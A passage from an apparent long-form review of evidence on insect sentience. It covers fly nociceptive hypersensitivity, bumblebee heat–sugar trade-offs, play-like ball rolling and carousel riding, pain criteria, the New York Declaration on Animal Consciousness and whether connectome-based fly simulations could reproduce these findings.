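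In the part of the nerve cord connected to the middle legs, the injured flies had about 40 percent less GABA, a transmitter that inhibits other neurons. Neighboring parts had lost less, and the brain had lost none. The researchers traced the loss to the death of inhibitory neurons. When they blocked cell death in those neurons, flies that lost a leg didn't become hypersensitive. When they reduced a GABA receptor in the damage-sensing neurons of uninjured flies, those flies started jumping at 38°C, so losing inhibition is enough to cause the hypersensitivity.

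A second laboratory confirmed the main result in July 2026. In *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026) tested flies the day before removing a leg, the day after, and on day 7, with at least 43 flies in each group. The injured flies jumped more at 38°C on day 7 but not on day 1, and they had lost GABA neurons from the nerve cord. The researchers didn't test the flies after day 7.

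Prokhorenko and Smyth also found that the effect depends on astrocytes, cells that respond to neurons and regulate them. Calcium activity in the nerve cord's astrocytes rose sharply four days after the injury and then died down. When they suppressed a calcium channel in the astrocytes, injured flies showed no further loss of GABA and didn't become hypersensitive. When they forced the channel open in uninjured flies, those flies jumped at 38°C about as often as injured ones.

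One can explain all of this without mentioning pain. Inhibitory neurons normally suppress the escape circuit. The injury kills some of them, so a weaker signal can set off a jump. Khuong and colleagues suggest that this change helps an injured animal by keeping it vigilant, and they cite experiments in which injured animals were better at escaping natural predators.

Some human neuropathic pain, the kind that follows nerve damage, also seems to involve a loss of inhibition in the central nervous system, so a simple mechanism in the fly's nerve cord doesn't count against pain. The mechanism alone isn't evidence of pain either, because people feel pain only when the signals reach the brain. Khuong and colleagues found that stimulating a fly's leg triggers the escape response only if the brain is involved, but they didn't show that the brain does anything with the stronger signal besides passing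 on the command to jump. It would be more informative to know whether injured flies learn to avoid a place where the floor was 38°C, or give up food to stay away from it.

A simulation would need a nerve cord to reproduce this result, which rules out the Shiu model and Eon's virtual fly. Minnick and colleagues' network and Muñoz Arias's models include one, so a modeler could delete 40 percent of the inhibitory neurons around the middle legs and check whether a weak heat signal now makes the fly jump. But Minnick and colleagues' network can't trigger the jump without a hand-added connection. Like the Shiu model, whose constants it shares, it also probably has no activity at rest. If its inhibitory neurons aren't firing, they aren't suppressing anything, and deleting them may have no effect.

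Even if the test worked, it would reproduce only the aftermath of the injury. In the living fly, the change takes days and involves astrocytes, overexcited neurons and dying cells. These models consist of neurons and synapses, and they have no process by which losing a leg would kill a cell in the nerve cord.

### Trading heat against sugar

If avoiding heat were a fixed reflex, an insect would avoid a hot surface equally whatever food was on it. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested this with 41 foragers from eight colonies. Each bee entered an arena alone and chose among four feeders. Two always held a 40 percent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the bee's group. One kind of feeder was pink and the other yellow, and the team swapped the colors between bees.

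In the first stage, all the feeders were at room temperature, and each bee made 5 to 10 trips from the nest. After a 45-minute break, the team heated the two feeders that always held 40 percent sugar to 55°C and let the bee forage again.

When all four feeders held 40 percent sugar, the bees made half their feeding visits to the two heatable feeders before these were hot and 30 percent afterward. They clearly disliked the heat. But the poorer the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often the bees fed from the hot ones. The evidence for a trade-off is that the quality of the alternatives made more difference when the rich feeders were hot than when they were cool. This comparison used 32 bees and gave a p-value of 0.039, slightly below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

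Gibbons and colleagues also argue that the bees relied on memory. A bee can't detect the concentration of unscented sugar water without tasting it. The bees landed on a feeder and left without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip but only 1.09 times on their last, which suggests they had learned which colors or places to choose. If so, the brain must take part in the decision. Crump and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, mention stronger evidence. They say the bees made similar choices in tests with only the learned cues and no sugar or heat. The main text of the bee paper doesn't describe those tests.

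A trade-off of this kind requires some common scale on which the bee can compare heat with sugar. Crump and colleagues point out that feelings of pleasure and pain plausibly provide such a scale in humans. The deflationary explanation is that a number can do the same job. Let $s$ be the percentage of sugar in the cool feeders, and let $c$ be the cost of the heat, measured in percentage points of sugar. Suppose the share of visits to the rich feeders is

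$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1\,(40 - c - s)}}.$$

The factor 0.1 is illustrative. With no heat, $c = 0$. Setting $c = 8.5$ for the hot feeders gives a share of 30 percent when all the sugar is equally rich, as in the experiment. As $s$ rises from 10 to 40, the share drops from 95 to 50 percent without heat and from 90 to 30 percent with it. The drop is steeper with heat, as it was in the bees, even though the formula contains nothing that anyone would call a feeling.

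Trade-offs also occur in animals that few people think can feel. Gibbons and colleagues cite work on *C. elegans*, which chooses between conflicting stimuli, but reply that their bees, unlike the worms, used learned cues to decide. That makes a local reflex very unlikely, but a bee could also store $c$ in memory and subtract it when it sees the right color. Gibbons and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a capacity for pain, without calling it proof.

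The experiment also can't show whether bees weigh their options the way phenomenal interface theory requires. Klein and Barron think a bee keeps separate values for food and safety, since fixed weights would make it ignore some balanced options. But the formula above uses fixed weights and fits the pattern well enough. Researchers could test the two ideas by offering a third feeder with moderate sugar and moderate heat and seeing whether bees sometimes prefer it to both extremes.

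Fruit flies seem to make a related adjustment. Gibbons and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ohashi and Sakai, who found that hungry flies respond less to noxious heat and that a signaling molecule called leucokinin regulates the change. To reproduce such adjustments, a simulated fly would need hunger, some way for hunger to alter its response to heat, and a memory of which cues go with heat and which with sugar, but Eon's fly has none of these.

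Minnick and colleagues' model comes closer. Its mushroom body can learn about punishment, and its valence signal combines approach and avoidance in one number, which is a kind of common scale. But a hand-written program steers the simulated fly. To test for a trade-off, the team could train the model to associate one odor with both strong sugar and heat and another with weak sugar, then let the fly choose between them, though the result would mean more if the network itself made the choice.

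### Shadows overhead

In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, Gibson and colleagues (2015) studied whether flies respond to threats with something like fear. They kept flies in an enclosed arena, passed a dark paddle overhead to imitate a predator, and tracked the flies with software.

In response to shadows, the flies ran faster, hopped more, and occasionally froze. More shadows produced a stronger response, which continued after the shadows stopped. In another test, shadows drove hungry flies off a patch of food, and the flies ran around for a while before coming back. The more shadows they had seen, the longer they stayed away.

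Gibson and colleagues looked for what they call emotion primitives, general features that different emotions share. They didn't set out to show that flies feel fear. The state should last beyond its cause (persistence), grow with repeated exposure (scalability), be positive or negative (valence), and affect whatever else the animal is doing (generalization). The flies' behavior fits all four. The announcement from Caltech, where the team worked, adds a fifth feature, that the state should also change how the animal reacts to unrelated things.

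Later work on flies supports this fifth feature. IRCN (2023), a neuroscience institute at the University of Tokyo, reported that calm flies ignored a visual object, while frightened flies ran away from it. The underlying study, *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*, traces the difference to neurons that release tachykinin, a neuropeptide.

A pure reflex can't explain these results, since it would end when the shadow had passed. But a single slowly fading quantity can explain a good deal. Gibson and colleagues themselves modeled the flies' state as a leaky integrator, which adds up exposure to the shadows and gradually loses what it has added. In the simplest version, each shadow adds 1 to a quantity $S$, which decays with time constant $\tau$. If $n$ shadows pass at intervals of $\Delta$ seconds, then just after the last one

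$$S_n = \frac{1 - e^{-n\Delta/\tau}}{1 - e^{-\Delta/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the fly returns to its food when $S$ falls to some threshold $\theta$. It then stays away for

$$T = \tau \ln\frac{S_n}{\theta}.$$

With $\tau = 10$ seconds, $\Delta = 1$ second and $\theta = 0.5$, again only as an illustration, one shadow keeps the fly away for about 7 seconds and ten shadows keep it away for about 26 seconds. One variable therefore produces both persistence and scalability. If the same variable also makes the fly leave its food and run, it accounts for much of what looks like valence and generalization.

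*Do Insects Have Emotions?* comments on experiments in which an unexpected drop of sugar seemed to make bumblebees optimistic. It argues that "motivation" and "arousal" describe the bees well enough, and that researchers should avoid the language of emotion until more careful experiments justify it. One could equally well call the flies aroused instead of afraid.

Defenders of insect feeling can fairly reply that neither the equation nor the change of vocabulary shows that the state is unfelt. Human fear also builds up with repeated threats and fades afterward, and someone could fit a similar curve to it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about experience either way. Gibson told Caltech that this kind of work can't answer whether flies have feelings. David Anderson, who runs the laboratory, defines emotions as brain states that can exist without conscious feelings, so that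 he can study them in flies and mice without settling that question.

Flies normally walk toward light, but according to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, flies with clipped wings lose this preference and may even avoid light. Damage to other organs has no such effect. Gluing the wings together works as well as clipping them, so the change need not be a response to the wound itself. The flies seem to be responding to being unable to take off, perhaps because flightless flies in the light are easy prey.

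The fly models would have trouble reproducing the timing of the shadow response. The 10 seconds in the example is 500 times the Shiu model's membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds. A network of such neurons could hold a state for that long only by passing activity around in loops, whereas a living brain can also use slow chemical signals. Mouse brains appear to need both. In a study described by Caltech, Kennedy and colleagues modeled neurons that stay active after a mouse meets a rat or only hears one. Models with only feedback loops or only released chemicals couldn't explain both how long the activity lasted and which stimulus had caused it, but models combining them could.

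The fly models have many feedback loops but very little slow chemical signaling. The Shiu model leaves out neuropeptides, so it can't include the effect of tachykinin. Runaway activity in some simulated smell circuits persists, but persistence isn't enough for defensive arousal, which has to grow with each shadow and then fade. Eon's simulated fly couldn't show such a state even if its brain model had one, because its body has no escape response.

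### Eight criteria for pain

No single experiment of this kind settles much, so some researchers count how many different signs of pain an animal shows. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 studies of six major insect groups, using eight criteria that Birch and others developed in 2021 for a British government review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Most of the examples in the right-hand column come from Crump and colleagues, but the one on learning comes from *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*.

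| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Example from insects |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Receptors for mechanical, chemical and heat damage |
| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from different senses | Higher brain regions in adult insects |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Such pathways in the adult insects studied |
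| Analgesia | Drugs or the body's own chemicals change responses to harm as they would if they reduced pain or distress | An anti-anxiety compound makes fruit flies avoid light less |
| Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against reward in a flexible way | Bumblebees accept heat for richer sugar |
| Flexible self-protection | Tends or guards the injured place | Hornworm caterpillars tend an injured leg |
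| Associative learning | Learns about harm in ways that go beyond linking it to one cue present at the same time | Fruit flies learn even with a gap between the cue and the harm |
| Analgesia preference | Seeks out a painkiller when injured | None. Injured honeybees took no more morphine than uninjured ones |

Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight criteria, as did cockroaches and termites, which counts as strong evidence for pain under the framework. Adult bees, wasps and ants met four, which counts as substantial evidence. For comparison, octopuses meet seven, according to the Chittka Lab at Queen Mary University of London, several of whose members worked on the review.

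Flies scored higher than bees, but that doesn't make them more likely to feel pain. Biologists have studied fruit flies intensively for decades, and a criterion that nobody has tested in bees counts as unmet. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect had failed a criterion, so the low scores mostly reflect missing studies rather than evidence that pain is absent.

Such gaps in the evidence can be filled quickly, as they were for bees. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (Groening, Venini and Srinivasan, 2017) noted that nobody had reported bees persistently grooming an injured part of the body, and suggested looking for trade-offs between avoiding harm and other needs. The heat and sugar experiment followed five years later. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) then reported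 the self-protection that had been missing. With that result, bees meet a fifth criterion and move into the "strong evidence" category.

The morphine result in the table is from an experiment by Groening and colleagues. Crump and colleagues don't count it as a failure to meet the criterion, because insects have no opioid receptors for morphine to act on. The bees also had access to the morphine feeder and the ordinary feeder at the same time, so they may not have connected a later effect with the right one. Both objections are reasonable, but they mean that we couldn't have learned much from the experiment whatever the result, and that nobody has yet tested bees fairly on this criterion.

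The totals also make the evidence look more varied than it is. An insect can't have pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions without having both the nociceptors and the regions, so any insect that meets the third criterion also meets the first two. All three concern anatomy. The drug evidence is weaker than a simple yes suggests, because local painkillers also affect how insects move and learn, as Crump and colleagues acknowledge.

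Shelley Adamo, one of the skeptics about the midbrain argument, wrote in *Do insects feel pain?* (2016) that nobody knew of any neural or behavioral indicators of the emotional side of pain in insects, and that robots show more humanlike pain behavior than insects do. The newer bee experiments partly answer her, since weighing heat against sugar requires the bee to treat heat as bad to some degree, but they don't show that the heat feels bad to the bee. I expect someone who thought insect pain very unlikely would take it more seriously after reading the review, but still not think it probable.

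The criteria are even less suited to computer models. A model built from the wiring of a fly's whole nervous system meets the three anatomical criteria before anyone runs it. The other criteria are harder to meet. The odor learning in Minnick and colleagues' model, for example, is too simple for the learning criterion. Testing a painkiller would be harder still, because these models have no receptors for a drug to act on. A modeler would have to decide in advance which synapses the drug weakens, and by how much.

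## Play-like behavior in bumblebees and flies

All eight of those criteria concern pain, but an animal that felt only pleasure would also be sentient. Bumblebees roll small balls without a reward, and some fruit flies repeatedly walk onto a spinning disk. If they do this because it feels good, they are sentient. The researchers who studied them began with the narrower question of whether these behaviors count as play.

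### What counts as play

For decades biologists identified play mainly by whether an animal seemed to be having fun, according to *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*. In 2005 Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behavior, proposed five criteria for identifying play that many researchers now use.

1. The behavior isn't fully functional where it occurs. It doesn't bring food, a mate or shelter, for example.
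2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
3. Its form or timing differs from that of the serious behavior it resembles.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way. A caged bear that paces the same line with the same number of steps isn't playing.
5. It starts when the animal is relaxed, which means fed, safe and free from stress.

The wording of the second criterion for play affects what play can show about sentience. *Playing it cool*, a study of young macaques, uses "voluntary, rewarding, or autotelic" (done for its own sake), which a behavior can satisfy without any pleasure. *Nature play in early childhood education*, a review of research on children, includes "pleasurable". Under that wording, one would have to know that a bee feels pleasure before calling its behavior play, so calling it play couldn't be evidence of pleasure. Both insect teams left "pleasurable"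 out of the criterion.

### Bees that roll balls

In 2017 researchers trained bumblebees to roll a ball for a reward, and noticed that bees also rolled balls lying in the tunnel between nest and food, though there was room to walk around them. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Do bumble bees play?* with 45 bees from one colony. For three hours a day over 18 days, the bees could walk from their nest along a clear path to sugar water and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls, each 15 millimeters across, lay on one side of the path, and the team had stuck nine more to the floor on the other side. To exclude accidental bumps, the team counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head-on, got on top of it and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds.

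Individual bees rolled balls between 1 and 117 times, for a total of 910. Before their first roll, they entered the two ball areas about equally often, 118 times for the loose balls and 99 for the fixed ones. Afterward they entered the loose-ball area 1,467 times and the fixed-ball area 952 times. The balls looked the same in both areas, so the bees seem to have come back for the movement.

Bees rolled balls most when they were three to seven days old. To test whether this was an effect of age or whether the balls had lost their novelty, the team gave balls to 46 other workers. Those at most three days old at the start averaged 11 rolls each, compared with 4 for those over ten days old. Young mammals also tend to play more than adults. Males rolled balls about as often as females, but their rolls lasted longer, averaging 4.8 seconds compared with 1.7. Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest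 that the males had more free time, since they don't collect food for the colony and there were no young queens to court.

The third experiment tested whether bees would come to like a place where they had rolled balls. On two consecutive days, 42 females walked to their food through a colored chamber, which the team switched between blue and yellow every 20 minutes. The chamber always held loose balls when it was one color and was empty when it was the other. Each bee then chose once between a blue chamber and a yellow one. Both were empty, and baffles kept the bee from seeing inside.

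Bees preferred yellow overall, but the balls shifted their choices. The team's statistical model gives an effect of 1.696 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.761. The odds of choosing yellow were therefore

$$e^{1.696} \approx 5.5$$

times as high for bees that had found balls in the yellow chamber as for bees that had found them in the blue one. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.2 to 24, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

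The comparison also doesn't show whether the bees liked rolling the balls. One chamber had loose balls and the other was empty, so the bees may have preferred a place with something to climb on or investigate. Putting fixed balls in the empty chamber would show whether rolling made the difference.

### Flies on a carousel

The journalist Christie Wilcox reports that a duck inspired the fly experiment. Years before he became a neurobiologist, Wolf Huetteroth watched the duck float down a fast river, fly back upstream and float down again, over and over. He later built a carousel to see whether flies would do anything similar, though he expected them to avoid it.

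Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) describe the fly experiment in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*. According to Northumbria University's *Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (2025), each fly lived alone under a small glass dome with food, water, open space and a disk. The disk turned constantly for 95 flies and stayed still for another 95. Cameras filmed each fly for 3 to 14 days.

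Some flies avoided the spinning disk and others made long, repeated visits. Wilcox, describing an early version of the study, reports that a small group spent at least 5 percent of their time on it (72 minutes a day), while most flies neither sought it out nor avoided it. This figure has to be compared with the time other flies spent on a still disk, because a fly wandering at random would spend 5 percent of its time on a disk that covered 5 percent of the floor. Quaglia adds in *The Inner Lives of Fruit Flies* that some flies came back on later days even after the disk had thrown them off.

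The most convincing test used two disks that spun alternately for five minutes each. Some flies moved back and forth to whichever disk was spinning. This makes lighting an unlikely explanation, because a fly attracted to a bright spot would have no reason to leave when the disk stopped. Food is also an unlikely explanation, since the flies could eat and drink without riding.

Accidents don't explain the visits either. According to Leipzig University (2025), the dome was about a centimeter high, too low for flies to reach the disk by flying. The researchers could also tell flies that walked on deliberately from those that jumped on in an uncoordinated way, and the unplanned visits came mostly from flies that otherwise avoided the carousel.

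But alternating the disks can't separate the effect of the ride from other effects of a running motor, such as vibration, slight warmth and the sight of something moving. The sight could matter because flies turn by reflex to follow a moving pattern. Researchers could test this by covering a spinning disk with a still, transparent floor, so that flies would see the movement and sense the vibration without being carried around.

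A Harvard team used that reflex to steer 48 male flies toward small plastic balls. Iwasaki explains in *Fruit Flies Can Be Guided to Interact With a Ball* that flies don't seek out objects that offer no obvious reward, so the team had to steer them. Pattison reports in *Fly ball!* that after repeated exposure the flies grabbed the balls, threw them and walked on top of them, in nearly 30,000 interactions. Unlike the bees, they came to prefer balls that didn't move. The flies clearly learned something about the balls, but this is weaker evidence of play than the carousel, because the researchers caused the first encounters.

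### How well the two studies meet the criteria

| Criterion | Bees rolling balls | Flies on the carousel |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate function | No food from the balls, and no bee tried to feed from one | No food or water gained by riding |
| Voluntary or rewarding | A clear path past the balls, and a preference for the color that went with them | Deliberate visits, with some flies following the rotation |
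| Different in form | Bees don't rotate flowers when they feed | Flies don't normally travel by being spun |
| Repeated but not rigid | Rolls of 0.4 to 31 seconds, over 2 to 601 millimeters | Repeated visits, with large differences between flies |
| Relaxed | Constant food, no handling during the experiment, nestmates present | Constant food and water, but no company |

The flies' living conditions are the weakest part of the carousel study. The flies spent up to two weeks alone, and isolation changes how flies behave. Galpayage Dona and colleagues avoided isolating their bees because it could have caused stress. The flies with a still disk were also alone, so isolation alone can't explain the result, but it might make a fly seek stimulation that it would otherwise ignore. The bees may have had a milder form of the same problem. Galpayage Dona and colleagues acknowledge that bees might roll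 balls because a laboratory offers less to do than a meadow.

Exploration explains the bees' behavior less well. A bee checking the balls for food should have lost interest soon after finding none, but rolling increased over several days before it declined. The bees also rolled balls in various directions, including toward the path, and often kept rolling after reaching a wall, so they weren't tidying up. Mating could explain rolling only in males, and the 17 males rolled balls 330 times but tried to mate only 16 times, always with another bee.

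It is harder to rule out that rolling balls is practice for handling flowers. Bees get faster at handling flowers with experience, and the peak age for rolling falls within the week when a young bee's mushroom bodies change most. But no bee got faster at rolling, and Olli Loukola, who worked on the 2017 experiment, points out that bees don't need to roll anything when they forage. He was commenting on a newer experiment. *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (Kovac, 2026) reports that 16 of 22 bees in that experiment worked out without training that they could roll a ball into the right pit and stand on it to reach a sugary fake flower. So moving balls can be useful to a bee, at least in a laboratory.

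But even if rolling is practice, it could still be fun. Practice would explain why evolution favored the behavior, while enjoyment might make a particular bee do it. Children's play may also prepare them for adult life, and they enjoy it.

Triphan and colleagues propose a different benefit. The carousel turns the fly without any movement command from its brain, which may help the brain learn how the body's motion sensors respond. Leipzig University also describes a plan to test whether males that have ridden the carousel are more successful at courtship. If they are, riding has a benefit, but we still wouldn't know whether flies enjoy it.

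### From play to pleasure

In learning experiments, a reward is anything that makes an animal more likely to return to what produced it. The bees' color preference shows that the chamber with the balls was rewarding in this sense. Pleasure is a feeling, and reward might work without it. Even people keep doing things they don't enjoy, such as picking at a scab.

Galpayage Dona and colleagues go further and suggest that rolling balls has "actual hedonic value" for bees, meaning that it feels good to them. They modeled their color test on one that researchers used in 1992 to show that rats find social play rewarding. Anyone who takes the rats' preference as a sign of enjoyment needs a reason to treat the bees' preference differently. One possible reason is that a rat's brain is much more like a human's, so what we know about human pleasure is a better guide to rats than to bees. The strength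 of this reason depends partly on the dispute over the midbrain argument. If Klein and Barron are right, the insect brain has the structures that matter, and the difference between rat and bee brains is less important.

Some researchers accept that the flies play but don't conclude that they feel pleasure. Samadi Galpayage, lead author on the bee study, told Wilcox that the flies met all the criteria for play, and that whether this was evidence of fun was "the next question". Huetteroth also hesitated to say that the flies were having fun, because flies can't reveal their motives. Quaglia, however, later describes him as convinced that they enjoy themselves. Burghardt, by contrast, thinks the flies could be feeling something like what people feel on a roller coaster, and sees no reason why invertebrates couldn't.

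Experiments on "learned helplessness" give this caution some support. Many animals that can't escape something unpleasant eventually stop trying, even when escape becomes possible again. Chittka and colleagues note that this also happens in cockroaches without heads, so behavior that looks like despair doesn't always require a brain, let alone a feeling. The comparison with play is limited, because a headless bee couldn't remember which color went with the balls. Chittka and colleagues still count both play studies among the findings that make experience in insects more probable.

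The play studies add to the injury experiments by showing behavior that a simple protective reflex can't explain. A fly that jumps off a hot plate is escaping harm, but nothing forces a fly onto a carousel. However, an animal that is driven to seek stimulation and can learn from reward would behave in much the same way whether or not it felt anything.

### A carousel for a simulated fly

A modeler could easily add a spinning disk to Eon's sandpit, but Eon's virtual fly would have no reason to return to it. The fly responds to taste and dust, and it can't learn where the disk is or whether it likes being there. It might still spend more time on a spinning disk than on a still one because the rotation kept turning it away from the edge. The modeler would have to distinguish deliberate visits from accidental ones, as Triphan and colleagues did.

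Deep reinforcement learning could easily train a simulated fly to return to the spinning disk. The modeler would give the fly a reward of 1 for each moment on the disk and 0 for each moment elsewhere. The fly's returns would show nothing about pleasure, because the modeler would have supplied the preference and could have trained the same fly to seek out a still disk or an empty corner.

Rewarding surprise would be less direct. Let $s$ be how fast the fly turns and $\hat{s}$ how fast it expects to turn, given its own movement commands. The reward is

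$$r = |s - \hat{s}|.$$

During ordinary walking, the fly's expected and actual turning nearly match, so the reward is close to zero. If the fly stands still on a disk that turns at 100 degrees per second, it expects no turning and gets a reward of 100. Suppose each ride removes a fifth of the remaining error. After $n$ rides the reward is $100 \times 0.8^n$, which is about 11 after ten rides. This fly would discover the carousel without being rewarded specifically for riding it, and would then lose interest as the reward fell.

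The surprise-seeking fly models, in simple form, the benefit that Triphan and colleagues propose, and it suggests an experiment on living flies. If living flies ride the disk to improve their predictions, they should visit it less often as they get used to it, and more often again when its speed changes. But the modeler would still have decided to make surprise rewarding in the simulation.

For the preference to arise from the fly's own wiring, the simulated body's motion sensors would have to activate the matching sensory neurons, and that activity would have to reach the dopamine neurons that signal reward in the mushroom body through measured connections alone. The dopamine would then have to change connections there, and those changes would have to steer the fly back. Minnick and colleagues' model has a mushroom body that learns, but the modelers supplied its punishment signal and a hand-written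 program did the steering.

The preference should also disappear when the modeler disconnects the motion sensors, or shuffles the wiring and tunes the shuffled version just as carefully. The model's predictions would then need to hold in real flies. Huetteroth told Quaglia that he was planning experiments to test whether neurons linked to enjoyment become active while a fly rides. If the model predicted which neurons these are, researchers could silence them in living flies and check whether the keen riders lose interest but still walk and feed normally. The Harvard team did something similar when it silenced H-Delta, a group of neurons in the central complex, in its ball-handling flies, which weakened their learned preference for balls that stay put.

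A connectome also comes from only one fly, and some flies seek out the spinning carousel while others avoid it. Nobody knows how the male whose nervous system Berg and colleagues mapped would have responded, so a model that avoids the carousel could be accurate. A fair test would need connectomes from several flies that researchers had already filmed on the carousel, and each model would have to match the behavior of the fly it was built from.

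## The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness

Jonathan Birch organized *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2024) with Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University in Canada, and Jeff Sebo, who directs a program on minds and ethics at New York University (NYU). They released it at a conference at NYU on 19 April 2024. Gordon Burghardt, whose criteria for play both insect teams used, was among the first 40 or so people to sign it.

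The first signatories also included Andrew Barron, who helped devise the midbrain argument, the bee researchers Lars Chittka and Matilda Gibbons, and Anil Seth, who doubts that simulating a brain would produce experience. The organizers then invited anyone with relevant expertise to sign. The declaration had 480 signatures by November 2024, and Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, reports 536 in January 2025.

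### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration makes three claims. The first is that there is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to birds and nonhuman mammals. The second is that the evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The third is that when there is a realistic possibility that an animal has conscious experience, it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting it.

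The declaration puts insects in the same category as fish and frogs, but it doesn't assert that insects feel anything. It gives no number for "realistic possibility", so people who put the chance that flies feel at 10 percent or at 80 percent could all sign it. A background document that the organizers published with the declaration describes the chance as high enough to justify more research and serious thought about welfare. Because this definition depends partly on what people ought to do, two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether it is high enough.

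Under the third claim, people should consider welfare risks and let the evidence guide their response. The claim includes no policy recommendations, so a biologist could sign the declaration and continue experimenting on flies, as some signatories do.

The background document lists ten findings from the previous decade, two of them about insects. One is the experiment in which bumblebees rolled balls. The other is about sleep in fruit flies, which have a "quiet" sleep with much less brain activity and an "active" sleep in which the brain stays busy while the body is still. Flies also sleep worse when isolated. A finding about crabs also briefly mentions bees as animals that weigh competing needs.

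The document's account of the ball experiment claims more than the experiment showed. It says that the bees rolled balls more when they were relaxed, and presents this as a sign that the experience was pleasant. But the researchers kept all their bees fed and undisturbed, and never compared relaxed bees with stressed ones. The document also says that the bees weren't rehearsing a skill they use elsewhere, but that possibility is hard to rule out.

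The sleep finding is less direct evidence of experience. People have many of their dreams in a sleep phase when the brain is about as active as when they are awake, so flies in active sleep might experience something too. But active sleep could also serve a purpose that doesn't require dreams, such as adjusting the brain's predictions.

### Lau's objections and the organizers' replies

The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* describes heated debate at the declaration's launch, including over whether to issue it at all.

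Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, made the most detailed case against the declaration in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter. He objects that the declaration is about experience, while the evidence for it is about flexible behavior, such as learning and solving problems, which can occur without experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can avoid obstacles there and learn to react to threats. Lau adds that decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. He concludes that none of the cited evidence points unequivocally to experience.

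The organizers don't claim that it does. Their background document compares the behaviors to the symptoms of a disease, which make the disease more likely without proving it. Let $F$ stand for "the animal feels" and $E$ for the observed behavior. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that bees feel, or odds of 1 to 9. If ball-rolling is three times as likely in a bee that feels as in one that doesn't, the odds become 3 to 9 and the chance rises to 25 percent. If it is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 10 percent. Evidence can therefore fall well short of "unequivocal" and still matter. To show that ball-rolling doesn't matter as evidence, Lau needs the stronger claim that it is about equally likely either way. Blindsight gives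 some support for that claim, since it shows a brain can guide fairly complex behavior without reported experience.

Birch told Lau that experience and the capacity for flexible behavior are different concepts but may turn out to be the same thing in practice, or at least closely related. He gives a fuller answer in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, a dialogue between a believer, a skeptic and a moderate. The moderate argues that we attribute feelings to other people because feelings best explain what they do, and that the same reasoning applies to a dog chasing a ball. The moderate adds that blindsight is a rare abnormality and nothing suggests that unfelt emotions drive human behavior in general, so it would be odd to invent an unfelt excitement just for dogs.

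This argument works well for dogs, whose brains are built much like ours. It is less convincing for flies, because the more a brain differs from a human one, the more plausible it is that it produces similar behavior in a different way. Someone who accepts the midbrain argument will think the difference in brains matters less.

Birch's skeptic also argues that a scientific explanation should rely only on causes that scientists have independently shown to exist and to be able to produce the effect. Feelings fail this test if people's knowledge of their own experience doesn't count as evidence. The moderate thinks it should count, at least as a starting point, and adds that if many animals do feel, scientists who follow such strict rules will keep missing it. The skeptic calls loosening the rules in this way a risky bet, and the moderate mostly agrees but thinks the risk is worth taking.

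Lau also objects to the use of signatures. He asks what "wide agreement" could mean when well-known researchers such as Joseph LeDoux doubt that even rodents are conscious, and he thinks the declaration gained attention through the media rather than through peer review. Andrews replies on her website, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, that a review paper gives only its authors' views, while a declaration can show that many experts accept a "fairly conservative position". That is a fair reason to collect signatures, but only people who agreed had a reason to sign, so the 536 signatures can't show what share of experts agree. They also add no evidence beyond the experiments themselves.

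He was right to worry about the headlines. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) credits the signatories with a conclusion they had deliberately avoided.

Birch says a claim needs positive evidence, in reply to the objection that almost anything is a "realistic possibility" if the bar is low enough. He told 80,000 Hours about an imaginary person who warns that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain, but only on Tuesdays. Nobody can disprove the warning, but no evidence supports it. Birch is also more restrictive than the declaration about which animals qualify. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) counts adult insects as sentience candidates but not insect larvae, spiders or nematode worms, for which he thinks the evidence is still too limited.

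Others think the declaration puts too much weight on consciousness research. *Rethinking animal consciousness research to prioritize well-being* discusses whether animal well-being should have to depend on more such research.

### Expert opinion on insects since 2024

In November 2025 Chittka and colleagues published a review of the evidence on insects, covering attention, prediction and the sense of one's own body as well as pain and play. They conclude that there is "an increasing probability" that insects have some form of experience, but that this is not certain.

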